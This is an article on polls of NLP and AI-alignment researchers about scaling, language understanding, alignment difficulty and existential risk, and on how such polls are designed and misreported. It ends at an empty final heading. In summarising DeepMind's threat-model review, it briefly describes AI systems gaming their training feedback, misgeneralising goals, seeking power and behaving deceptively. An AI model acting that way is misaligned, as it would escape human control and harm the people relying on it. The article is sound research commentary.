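# Surveys of alignment and NLP researchers on contested technical questions

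## Who is polled, and what a poll of specialists can show

Since 2020, several groups have polled researchers who study language models, or who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), about questions their own fields have not settled. Each of these specialist polls targets one research community, while broader surveys include AI researchers of every kind. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for instance, drew on 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The specialist polls are far smaller, but they are of interest because the respondents' daily work involves the question in dispute.

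### Two research communities

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers build and study computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs and chatbots. They publish at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and its public archive of papers makes these researchers fairly easy to count. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues found 6,323 people who had written at least two such papers in about three years (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022).

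The other community works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Many of its members also study existential risk from AI, through technical or governance research. Members work on safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Much of their discussion takes place on web forums like LessWrong, and no association keeps a list of members. Without such a list, Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, wrote to the research team at MIRI, where he worked, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He then asked contacts at five other organisations to pass his questions on to colleagues who studied long-term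 AI topics. The contact at OpenAI posted them in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many of its members fitted the description. Bensinger's total of about 117 recipients includes that guess.

### Three disputed questions

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) with largely the same method. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Sceptics expect some problems to require explicit representations of grammar and meaning, or strong assumptions that experts design into a system beforehand (inductive biases). Claims about scaling vary in strength, so a researcher can doubt that it will solve every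 important problem in NLP and still regard large models as a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is as capable as people across most tasks.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause one, often called "P(doom)", vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the figure at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who believes it is effectively zero.

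How hard alignment is depends largely on whether developers can learn from failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that developers will have to get alignment right on their first critical try with a dangerously capable system. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through Yudkowsky's arguments one by one in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* and listed some of the sources of disagreement, such as whether capabilities will rise smoothly and whether AI systems will become useful for alignment work before they become capable of advanced deception.

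Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think alignment is hard but the risk is modest, because they expect governments and companies to hold back from building the most dangerous systems. Someone who thinks alignment is easy may still fear deliberate misuse or a war that AI makes worse.

### How such a poll works

Organisers begin with a target population, the full group whose views they want to describe. If they have a list of names, they can invite everyone on it and calculate a response rate, the share of the people invited who answered. Bensinger received 44 replies from about 117 recipients, a response rate of roughly 38%. Open calls don't provide a response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw them. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruited nearly all of their roughly 125 alignment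 researchers this way, through a post on LessWrong. Michael and colleagues also relied mostly on open calls, but they had counted their population, so they could calculate that their 327 eligible respondents made up about 5% of it. Both methods risk selection bias, because the people whom the organisers reach, or who choose to answer, may differ from the rest.

Many polls ask respondents how far they agree with a statement. Michael and colleagues offered four grades of agreement, with no neutral option, so that respondents would have to take a side. Those who could not judge could answer that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little. Berg and colleagues used five grades, and Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh used eleven in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026). Their group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), wants AI systems to show compassion for all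 sentient beings. It put its statements first to a panel of researchers and then to readers of an online forum.

Answers on a scale of this kind can be hard to interpret. CaML acknowledges in its report on the results, *What is the alignment community thinking*, that it cannot distinguish voters who considered a question and chose the middle from voters who had no idea. One reader told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he interpreted terms such as "post-AGI". The DeepMind researchers often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and concluded afterwards that they should have collected two scores.

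Other questions ask for a number. Bensinger asked for the probability that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the probability that this will happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers collected in February 2026 by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. Attendees were asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Respondents to an August 2020 poll had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five possible routes and a category for everything else. Their answers show which dangers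 researchers find most plausible, but a respondent who thinks catastrophe almost impossible could give the same answers as one who thinks it nearly certain.

Some organisers add meta-questions, which ask respondents to predict how their colleagues will answer. Michael and colleagues had respondents choose one of five bands (0–20% agreement, 20–40% and so on). Berg and colleagues repeated each statement in the form "I think the community believes X". The prediction gap is the predicted share of agreement minus the actual share, so if respondents expect 60% agreement and 40% agree, the gap is 20 points. Bensinger took a looser approach in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, inviting forum readers to guess his results before they looked at them.

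Some studies of specialists take other forms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, consists of interviews based on a standard list of questions, partly to capture ideas too vague or intuitive for a questionnaire. The table covers the main polls.

| Poll | Date | Population | Invited | Respondents | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on AI risk scenarios | August 2020 | Prominent AI safety and governance researchers | 135 | 75 | Probability of each scenario, given a catastrophe |
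| Bensinger | May 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | About 117 | 44 | Two probabilities |
| Michael and colleagues (NLP Community Metasurvey) | May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent ACL papers (6,323 people) | Mostly open call | 327 in the target population, 480 in all | Four-point agreement; meta-questions |
| *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* | 2022 | One company's alignment team | Not stated | 8 | Graded agreement with each argument on a list |
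| Berg and colleagues | Early 2024 | Technical alignment researchers | Open call | About 125 | Five-point agreement; meta-questions |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | February 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | Not stated | 59 who agreed to publication | Probability; year of AGI; five-point scale on resources |
| Brazilek and colleagues (CaML) | July 2026 | Researcher panel, then forum readers | Panel, then open call | 14 on the panel; 1,444 public votes over 15 statements | Eleven-point agreement |

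### The PhilPapers surveys as a model

Michael and colleagues took their design from a survey of professional philosophers that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, ran in November 2009. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) describe the method in *What do philosophers believe?* They chose 99 leading departments, nearly all strong in the analytic tradition of the English-speaking world, and targeted their 1,972 regular faculty members. Each received an email, with reminders after one and two weeks. Of the target group, 931 completed the survey, a response rate of 47.2%. Outsiders could also take part, which brought the total to 3,226, but Bourget and Chalmers drew their main results from the target group. The survey had 30 questions, such as theism or atheism, and respondents could accept a position, lean toward it, or select one of several options for not choosing.

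In a separate metasurvey at almost the same time, 727 people (216 of them from the target group) estimated what percentage of the target group would favour each position. Individual estimates from the target group were off by about 15 percentage points on average. Philosophers expected their colleagues to split evenly on the distinction between analytic statements (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones (true because of how the world is), but about 71% of those who took a side accepted it.

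Bourget and Chalmers argue that such errors are harmful because a field's received wisdom depends less on what most members believe than on what they think most members believe. A philosopher who wrongly thinks that her colleagues reject a premise may leave it out of an article, which makes the article weaker by her own standards.

The survey ran again in 2020, now with 100 questions and a target population of 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. This group was too broad for a useful comparison with the 2009 one, so the organisers measured change over time using only the original 30 questions and 100 departments similar to those of 2009, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers had answered.

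A "swing" is the change in a position's score between the 2009 and 2020 surveys of philosophers. The score is the percentage of respondents who endorse only that position, minus the average of such percentages across all the positions on offer. If 50% hold one view and 30% its rival, the average is 40%, and the two views score +10 and −10. Subtracting the average keeps a general rise in willingness to take a side from counting as a gain for any position. The largest swing was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowledge stay the same in every context. On aesthetic value, the leading answer changed from objective to subjective. Philosophers had wrongly predicted that the subjective answer would lead in 2009.

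Repeating the survey also made it possible to follow individuals. Among people who answered both times, most swings were less than two points. Where departments had moved further than their long-standing members, much of the difference seemed to come from younger faculty who had not taken the first survey. A field's balance of opinion can evidently shift even when hardly anyone in it changes their mind.

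### What convergence would look like

Convergence means that a community's answers to a question become less spread out over time. To detect it, researchers must ask the same population the same question at two different times and compare the spread of answers.

If every researcher lowered their estimate of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the median would fall by ten points but the spread of answers, and so the disagreement, would not change. For probabilities, a convenient measure of spread is the interquartile range, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the answers. For agreement with a statement, one can use p(1 − p), where p is the share who agree. This is highest, at 0.25, for an even split, and falls to 0.21 at 70% agreement and 0.09 at 90%. By this measure, the philosophers came to disagree less about compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic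 world, because it already led in 2009 and then gained support. They came to disagree more about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, because the minority who would not divert it grew.

Surveys can seem to ask the same question while defining its terms differently. The Summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual work. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked about "human-level AI", meaning AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Michael and colleagues didn't define AGI and told respondents to use their own definitions. Answers to these questions could differ because of the definitions alone.

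Comparing polls of different populations can mislead in the same way, and so can a change within one population. If doubters leave a field or stop answering its polls, the spread of answers narrows even if nobody has changed their mind. The PhilPapers organisers could check for this because some of the same people answered both times. No two polls in the table share both a question and a population.

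### Agreement and truth

Even a poll that showed convergence would only measure what researchers believe. Bourget and Chalmers note that in science, people often take the prevalence of a view among experts as strong evidence that it is correct, as with evolution or climate change. They don't make that claim for philosophy, where opinion arguably converges less over time. PhilPapers, in its design notes for the 2009 survey, more bluntly calls votes "likely to be a poor guide to philosophical truth". Michael and colleagues similarly warn that the issues in their own survey "cannot be resolved by majority vote". In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2015) compares philosophy with the hard sciences mainly in terms of convergence to the truth, which requires more than agreement, since a community can also agree on a mistake.

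Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence when they reached it separately and tested their views against results along the way. If they read the same essays, or entered the field because they already shared its central worry, their agreement may add little to the arguments that first persuaded them.

The three disputes differ in how well evidence can test them. Each time a laboratory trains a larger model, it provides new evidence about scaling. Work on alignment can be partly tested because researchers can study failures in current systems, though they also dispute whether those lessons apply to much more capable systems. Forecasts of existential catastrophe can be tested almost not at all. If one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe before 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 50%, a few years without one will provide little evidence about which estimate is more accurate.

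## Three readings of the polls: growing agreement, lasting division, or too little evidence

People who have run or debated these polls read the results in three ways. Some think researchers agree more than their public arguments suggest. Some think the field is divided on basic questions and will stay that way. Others doubt that the polls provide enough evidence to decide, given who answered and how vague the questions were.

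### Agreement beneath the arguments

Researchers write at length about the points on which they differ and say less about what they share, so anyone who follows their debates may overestimate the distance between them. In November 2022, eight members of Google DeepMind's safety team published a review that supports this view. They had read the best-known threat models, which are accounts of how AI could come to cause an existential catastrophe, and sorted them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to the catastrophe. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, collects the review with the team's other posts on the subject. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, one of the eight.)

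The team distinguished two technical causes. In specification gaming, developers give feedback during training that rewards outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would not have chosen. In goal misgeneralisation, the system remains competent in situations unlike its training data but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. In this account, catastrophe then results either from a system that seeks power because power helps it reach its goal, or from complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

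Five of the threat models, including those of Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, combined both causes with power-seeking. The team then considered which route would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe, and chose an account of the same type, closest to Cotra's. It concluded that there may be "more agreement between alignment researchers than their disagreements might suggest".

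That agreement is narrower than it sounds, because the team had set aside the question of how probable a catastrophe is and noted that researchers still disagreed about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution. It had also left out accounts in which the main danger is poor human decisions about how to use AI. Even within these limits, one reader of the review thought a different story more plausible, in which training directly rewards deceptive behaviour and no system has to plan a deception to gain power. A team member replied that he would put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 in favour of catastrophes involving explicit deception.

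People can share a threat model and still disagree widely. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Shah, one of the eight, says most people in AI safety expect that without a massive effort, AI systems will end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, sees "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default. He can hold that view and still think the review describes the most likely route to a catastrophe. Krakovna doubts parts of the route. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, with more than 70 examples, but the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weaker. She considers the theoretical arguments that AI systems will become goal-directed inconclusive.

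### Agreement on what laboratories should do

The highest levels of agreement in any specialist poll come from a survey about safety practices, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt. The team invited 92 people, and 51 replied. Respondents rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or said they didn't know.

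The average rating was above zero for all 50 practices, and 1.39 overall. Raters disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. For each of seven practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits, 98% of raters agreed. A majority agreed with every practice except notifying other laboratories before deploying a powerful model. About 42% supported that and 13% opposed it, while the rest were neutral or didn't know. *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for a wider audience, describes the support for many of the practices as overwhelming.

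Some of the statements were hard to reject, such as that companies should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" or pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Two people can strongly agree with these statements while having very different ideas of what is appropriate or sufficient. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they regard this as "a feature, not a bug", because broad support gives later work on the details a starting point. Respondents agreed less with more specific measures. Mean agreement was 1.8 for safety restrictions in general, 1.3 for releasing a model in stages, and 0.6 for not deploying models much more capable than any existing one.

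Researchers can agree on practice while disagreeing on the technical questions. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. Someone who thinks the loss has probability *p* should support the precaution if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. A risk assessment is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, so a researcher who puts *p* at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both favour one. We can infer from their agreement only that both estimates are above a low threshold. Holding back a much more capable model costs a company far more, which may be one reason support for it was weaker, but the survey had no question about respondents' reasons.

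The survey's organisers also invited the same 92 people to a workshop, and 21 came. They discussed obstacles to agreeing on best practices, including differing views about when AGI will arrive and the lack of an agreed definition of it. They also listed as an open research question how to test, in a falsifiable way, whether an AI system is aligned. So members of a group that almost unanimously supported testing for dangerous capabilities did not think anyone yet knew how to test for alignment.

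### Disagreement as the main finding

Other organisers started from the disagreement and found plenty of it. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* opens by observing that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk, and that online debate is becoming tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* began with the question of whether everyone in AI safety agrees on the fundamentals. Its author chose to ask people directly because many opinions exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". This is a problem for DeepMind's review, which covered popular writings, because published threat models may be more alike than the views researchers have never written down.

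Researchers also disagree about where their own field stands. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) launched CaML's first round of polls in June with *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, explaining that people they had spoken to had very different intuitions about the alignment community's views. The organiser of the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders reported some areas of broad consensus, but his main impression was that leaders "have a wide range of views". In memos for the summit, some attendees thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models, while others held that current models are meaningfully misaligned. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research is a workable strategy or merely a hope.

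The field's institutions may keep the division going. The forum post *aog's shortform* describes two influential clusters. One includes MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group Pause AI, and is united by high estimates of the chance of catastrophe and a focus on pausing or stopping AI development. The other includes Anthropic, the research centre Constellation and the testing organisation METR, and works on practical safety techniques in cooperation with AI companies. Researchers who changed their minds about the risk might also have to reconsider their employer and strategy, which gives them some reason not to change their minds.

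These results are hard to compare with the 2023 survey because the questions were chosen differently. CaML looked for controversial statements. Schuett and colleagues drew theirs from what companies already did or planned to do, proposals in the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. Even if the same people had answered both surveys, they would probably have disagreed more on CaML's statements and mostly agreed on those from Schuett and colleagues.

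### Who came to the summit

Doubts about whether the polls can show how far researchers agree were sharpest in an argument under the results of the February 2026 survey. A critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a particular circle, which he associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), Constellation, and Trajan House, an Oxford building where several effective altruist organisations have worked. Attendees then received a reading list of memos, some by the circle's most central figures. Several widely read memos argued for giving priority to "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize lasting power. When the organisers polled attendees, 73% wanted more resources for that problem. The critic argued that presenting this as agreement among the field's leaders mostly amplified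 existing voices. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

The organiser, who posts as OllieBase and leads the AI events programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded that the event selected for people concerned with existential risk, that the agenda and some popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some attendees had answered after reading them. But the organisers chose which memos to highlight only at first, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos on the dangers of AI that obeys its users did well in the voting, while some of those the organisers had highlighted did not. He thought it likely that many attendees had answered before reading much, though he lacked the full data. Without a record of what each attendee had read before answering, neither side could show how much the memos had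 affected the answers.

Richard Ngo, whose threat model was one of the five in DeepMind's largest group, thought the organiser had missed the point. He wrote that several other schools of thought also care about existential risk, including those around MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and research on interactions among many AI systems and human institutions. An attendee replied that about two and a half of these five schools had been "decently" represented. Ngo was more concerned that the survey averaged the views of a few real intellectual leaders with those of many people who were not leaders. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI's. He expected the summit to do moderately well by that measure.

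Howie Lempel raised a similar objection to CaML's July poll. He pointed out that about five of the 14 researchers on its panel seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or the possible sentience of digital minds, and that another focused on astronomical suffering. He thought hardly anyone would say that close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on such subjects. CaML accepted the point and offered to move its warning about the panel from near the end of the report to the top.

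### What the statements meant

Vasco Grilo, a reader, told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Depending on the definition, he could say that the "post-AGI" world had already begun or that it would never come. He could not judge whether benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) "will become useless" without knowing how many, from what date, and how useless. He wanted questions precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site, though he recognised that fewer people would then take part. He would put very little weight on the survey's results, partly because he distrusted answers that people give to such hard questions in a few minutes. CaML had asked readers to spend less than five minutes on 15 statements, or under 20 seconds each. The experts in the 2023 survey worked at a similar pace, taking a median of 11 minutes to answer between 30 and 50 statements.

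CaML told respondents to read most claims about the future as referring to roughly the next two years. It defined a "useless" benchmark as one whose results no longer count as evidence about how models behave outside tests, and percentage of agreement as a respondent's credence, meaning how probable they thought the statement was.

Some people still misunderstood the questions. One statement held that if animals still exist in a post-AGI world, "animal suffering will not persist". Two readers took this to mean that no animal would suffer at all, and one of them said he would have answered differently if the statement had been about "most" suffering. Miles Tidmarsh, one of the organisers, explained that anyone who expected major action to end factory farming and relieve suffering in the wild would agree with the statement. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have voted on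 opposite sides. Another respondent told CaML that he had changed an answer "quite a lot" after an organiser's comment showed him he had misunderstood the question. Jonah Woodward, who expected to lead future rounds, promised to think about how specific the questions should be, but warned that more clarification could make them less accessible.

### Where the readings part

Choosing between these readings depends partly on whether researchers' answers have changed over time. DeepMind's review, the 2023 survey and the polls that find disagreement each cover a single point in time, so none of them can show a change. CaML's monthly rounds could, if CaML repeats its statements word for word and attracts similar respondents.

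Which reading is right also depends on whether the organisers asked the right people. Much of the evidence for agreement comes from overlapping groups. Four of the eight people who wrote DeepMind's review (Krakovna, Shah, Mary Phuong and Zachary Kenton) are among the 33 respondents whom Schuett and colleagues name. A poll that invited people from every school of thought would be a fairer test, but there is no settled list of schools. For example, Aog places Anthropic in the same cluster as Constellation, while Ngo treats Anthropic as separate because he finds its members more favourable to racing ahead with AI.

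Respondents may also have understood the statements differently from one another. Vague wording probably raised agreement in the 2023 survey, but CaML suspects that confusion over terms lowered it in its own poll. Some respondents who denied that AI safety neglects non-human suffering were comparing the field with ordinary opinion, while those who agreed were more likely to compare its efforts with the amount of suffering at stake.

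## What NLP researchers said in 2022 about scaling, understanding and risk

The NLP Community Metasurvey (Michael et al.) ran in May and June 2022 and drew far more respondents than any poll of alignment researchers. Respondents gave their own views on 32 statements and predicted their colleagues' views, so the results show both how divided NLP researchers were and how divided they thought they were.

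### Statements and respondents

The organisers looked for issues that researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about. They brainstormed a long list, voted to keep about 30, and tested the draft on about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments. They then asked in group calls which questions seemed leading or hard to answer, and revised the wording. Because the organisers set out to find controversies, an even split on one statement is weak evidence that NLP researchers disagree about most things.

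Most of the statements express a firm opinion, and firm wording can push people towards agreement. Survey designers sometimes guard against this by showing some respondents a negated version of each statement. Michael and colleagues considered this but decided it would complicate the analysis. They also thought that the people who attack an opinion may not be the ones who would defend its opposite. Without negated versions, nobody can tell how much the wording affected agreement.

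The organisers deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined. Any definition of AGI would have drawn objections from some respondents, and defining understanding might have settled the question in advance. The organisers instead asked respondents to use each word as they thought the community should use it. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3–5% answered that a statement about understanding was ill-posed.

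To find respondents, the organisers emailed ACL members, posted on Twitter, WeChat and Slack (a workplace chat service), handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to some of the most prolific authors. They promised to donate $10 to charity for each response. Michael and colleagues report that the most common routes to the survey were Twitter (37%) and the email to ACL members (21%). About three-quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or join discussions of NLP.

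These channels reached researchers in the United States better than those in Asia and the Pacific. People living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Extra efforts to reach researchers in China brought few replies. Academics, including students, made up 73% of the sample and company researchers 22%. Two-thirds of respondents were men and a quarter were women, roughly the same balance as at an earlier ACL conference.

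The published percentages leave out respondents who did not take a side, at most 20% on any statement. They also count "weakly agree" as agreement, which can make a view look firmer than it is, because the instructions told respondents to choose that option even if they only just leaned that way. For example, 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and job opportunities falling by at least half from their peak, but only 7% agreed outright.

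The table gives results for the statements most relevant to scaling, understanding and risk, with their wording shortened. A positive gap means respondents overestimated how many of their colleagues agreed.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% | −12 |
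| Some important problems will require expert-designed inductive biases | 51% | 37% | −14 |
| A top-five system of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | −19 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% | −2 |
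| A multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% | −7 |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% | +11 |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Automation could plausibly transform society this century | 73% | 57% | −16 |
| An AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% | 37% | +1 |
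| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world | 87% | 71% | −16 |

### Scaling and its alternatives

Only 17% of respondents agreed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP", given computing power and data "that could come to exist this century". Michael and colleagues call this view scaling maximalism and treat it as a strong version of Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

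Respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough did not have to accept any particular alternative. Half of all respondents thought that "discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory", such as explicit records of word senses and grammatical relations, would be necessary for some important problems. A similar share, 51%, said the same of "expert-designed strong inductive biases", such as a universal grammar or a symbolic system built into the model. Since 83% doubted that scaling would be enough, at least about a third of respondents must have done so without thinking that explicit linguistic structure was necessary. They may have expected new learning methods or better data to solve the problems that scaling could not.

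Women were much more likely than men to think linguistic structure would be necessary (65% compared with 42%). The survey had no question about reasons, and the difference might partly reflect respondents' subfields.

A larger majority of respondents, 61%, thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would "take clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results" of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised the organisers, who thought that the most-cited systems of 2022 used little from cognitive science beyond rough versions of neurons, attention and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and that those ideas were more than 50 years old.

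Respondents agreed far more about how the field spent its effort. Most thought it focused too much on scale (72%) and on benchmark scores (88%), and 82% wanted more use of insights from fields such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Someone who expects larger models to keep improving can hold all three opinions, for example because they think too many people already work on scaling. Michael and colleagues wonder why researchers don't do more interdisciplinary work if so many want it, and suggest that few people know how to get useful results from it.

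Respondents also chose which area they thought would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years, a question with no strongly worded claim to accept or reject. The most common answer, at 33%, was problem formulation and task design, which means deciding what systems should be asked to do and how to set up the task. Hardware and data scaling came second with 27%. Although scaling maximalism was rare in 2022, many researchers still expected scaling to produce a large share of the important advances.

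### Whether language models could understand language

Respondents split 51% to 49% on whether "some generative model trained only on text" could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The statement concerned what is possible in principle, so respondents could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything. Disagreeing meant claiming that no amount of text and computing power would be enough.

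Support rose to 67% for multimodal models, which also learn from images, sensor readings or other data. At least some researchers evidently thought that a system must learn from more than text before its words can have meaning.

Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, even in principle, while 51% thought a model could acquire understanding from text alone. At least about 15% must therefore have believed that a model could gain understanding this way but that text-only tests could not reliably detect it. A researcher who holds that view can accept that a larger model scores higher and still deny that it understands more.

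Opinion on whether text-only models could understand language varied widely by region and gender. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought they could, compared with 31% in Europe. The figure was 58% among men and 37% among women. The overall result therefore depends on who answered. Weighting each region by its share of the ACL's membership would lower overall agreement from 51% to roughly 46%.

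Michael and colleagues chose not to make such corrections because they had demographic figures only for ACL members or conference attendees, not for recent authors. They also had so few respondents from Asia (about 26 from Asia and the Pacific together) that giving them more weight would mostly have amplified noise, and those few might not have been representative of researchers there. The near-even split still describes the sample reasonably well, but it is not precise enough to show which side had a majority in the field.

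### AGI, social change and catastrophe

Of the researchers surveyed, 57% regarded recent large-scale models as "significant steps toward the development of AGI", and 58% said that understanding AGI and its possible benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Among those who thought it should be a priority, 74% saw recent progress as a step towards AGI, compared with 37% of the others.

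More respondents (73%) thought that automation by AI could plausibly cause economic and social change this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nearly a quarter (23%) agreed with that but did not think AGI should be a priority. In their view, AI could transform work without becoming generally intelligent, or at least without NLP researchers having to study AGI.

Of the respondents who took a side, 36% thought that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". This result drew the most attention outside the field. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be less confident that people can manage dangerous technology because AI has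 harmed them more than others.

Respondents criticised this statement heavily. Some said they would have agreed if it had described a milder disaster than all-out nuclear war, and Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% of respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. But "plausible" can mean anything from "possible" to "likely", and those who read it as "possible" could agree while putting the probability very low. Fewer than 36% may therefore have thought such an extreme catastrophe likely.

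Respondents also imagined different events. Some dismissed the idea that AI could start a nuclear war, because they thought nobody would give it control of the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by an AI system supplying one minor warning signal could be catastrophic when international tensions were high. A third group objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI", because people choose the training data, design the model and decide where to deploy it. None of these scenarios requires an AI system that pursues its own goals, as the systems in alignment researchers' threat models do.

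Many respondents who found catastrophe plausible were still optimistic about NLP. Of those who expected its future impact to be positive, 32% agreed with the catastrophe statement, compared with 60% of those who did not expect a positive impact. The optimists who agreed may have thought catastrophe possible but very unlikely, or thought the benefits large enough to justify the danger.

Many respondents were concerned about harm, and 77% said private firms had too much influence over the field, but only 41% thought governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. Several said their answer depended on whether the rules would cover development or deployment, or on whether general laws on privacy and energy use counted. A majority (59%) said it is unethical to release a system that people can easily use to do harm; 74% of women and 53% of men agreed.

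### How others reported the answers

Many people learned of these results through the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It charted the answers under short headings that Michael and colleagues had used in their paper but not shown to respondents. The statement on catastrophe became "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", without the word "plausible". The report also left out respondents' predictions of each other's answers, so readers could not see that scaling maximalism had far less support than NLP researchers expected.

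News outlets distorted the statement further. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), an article in the business magazine Fortune, reported that 36% of experts were "warning" of such an outcome and attributed the survey to Stanford. But respondents who weakly agreed that the outcome was plausible were not necessarily warning of it. IT-Online, using material from the company Atlas VPN, reported that more than a third of credible AI experts believed AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century, which turned a judgement that the event was plausible into a forecast that it would happen.

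The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* also changed the meaning of other answers. It reported that the 73% who foresaw sweeping social change thought automation "potentially problematic for society", although the statement concerned the size of the change, not whether it would be bad. It also reported that the 49% who denied that text-only models could ever understand language saw "no signs" that they could, which is a much weaker position.

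### Why respondents overestimated support for scaling

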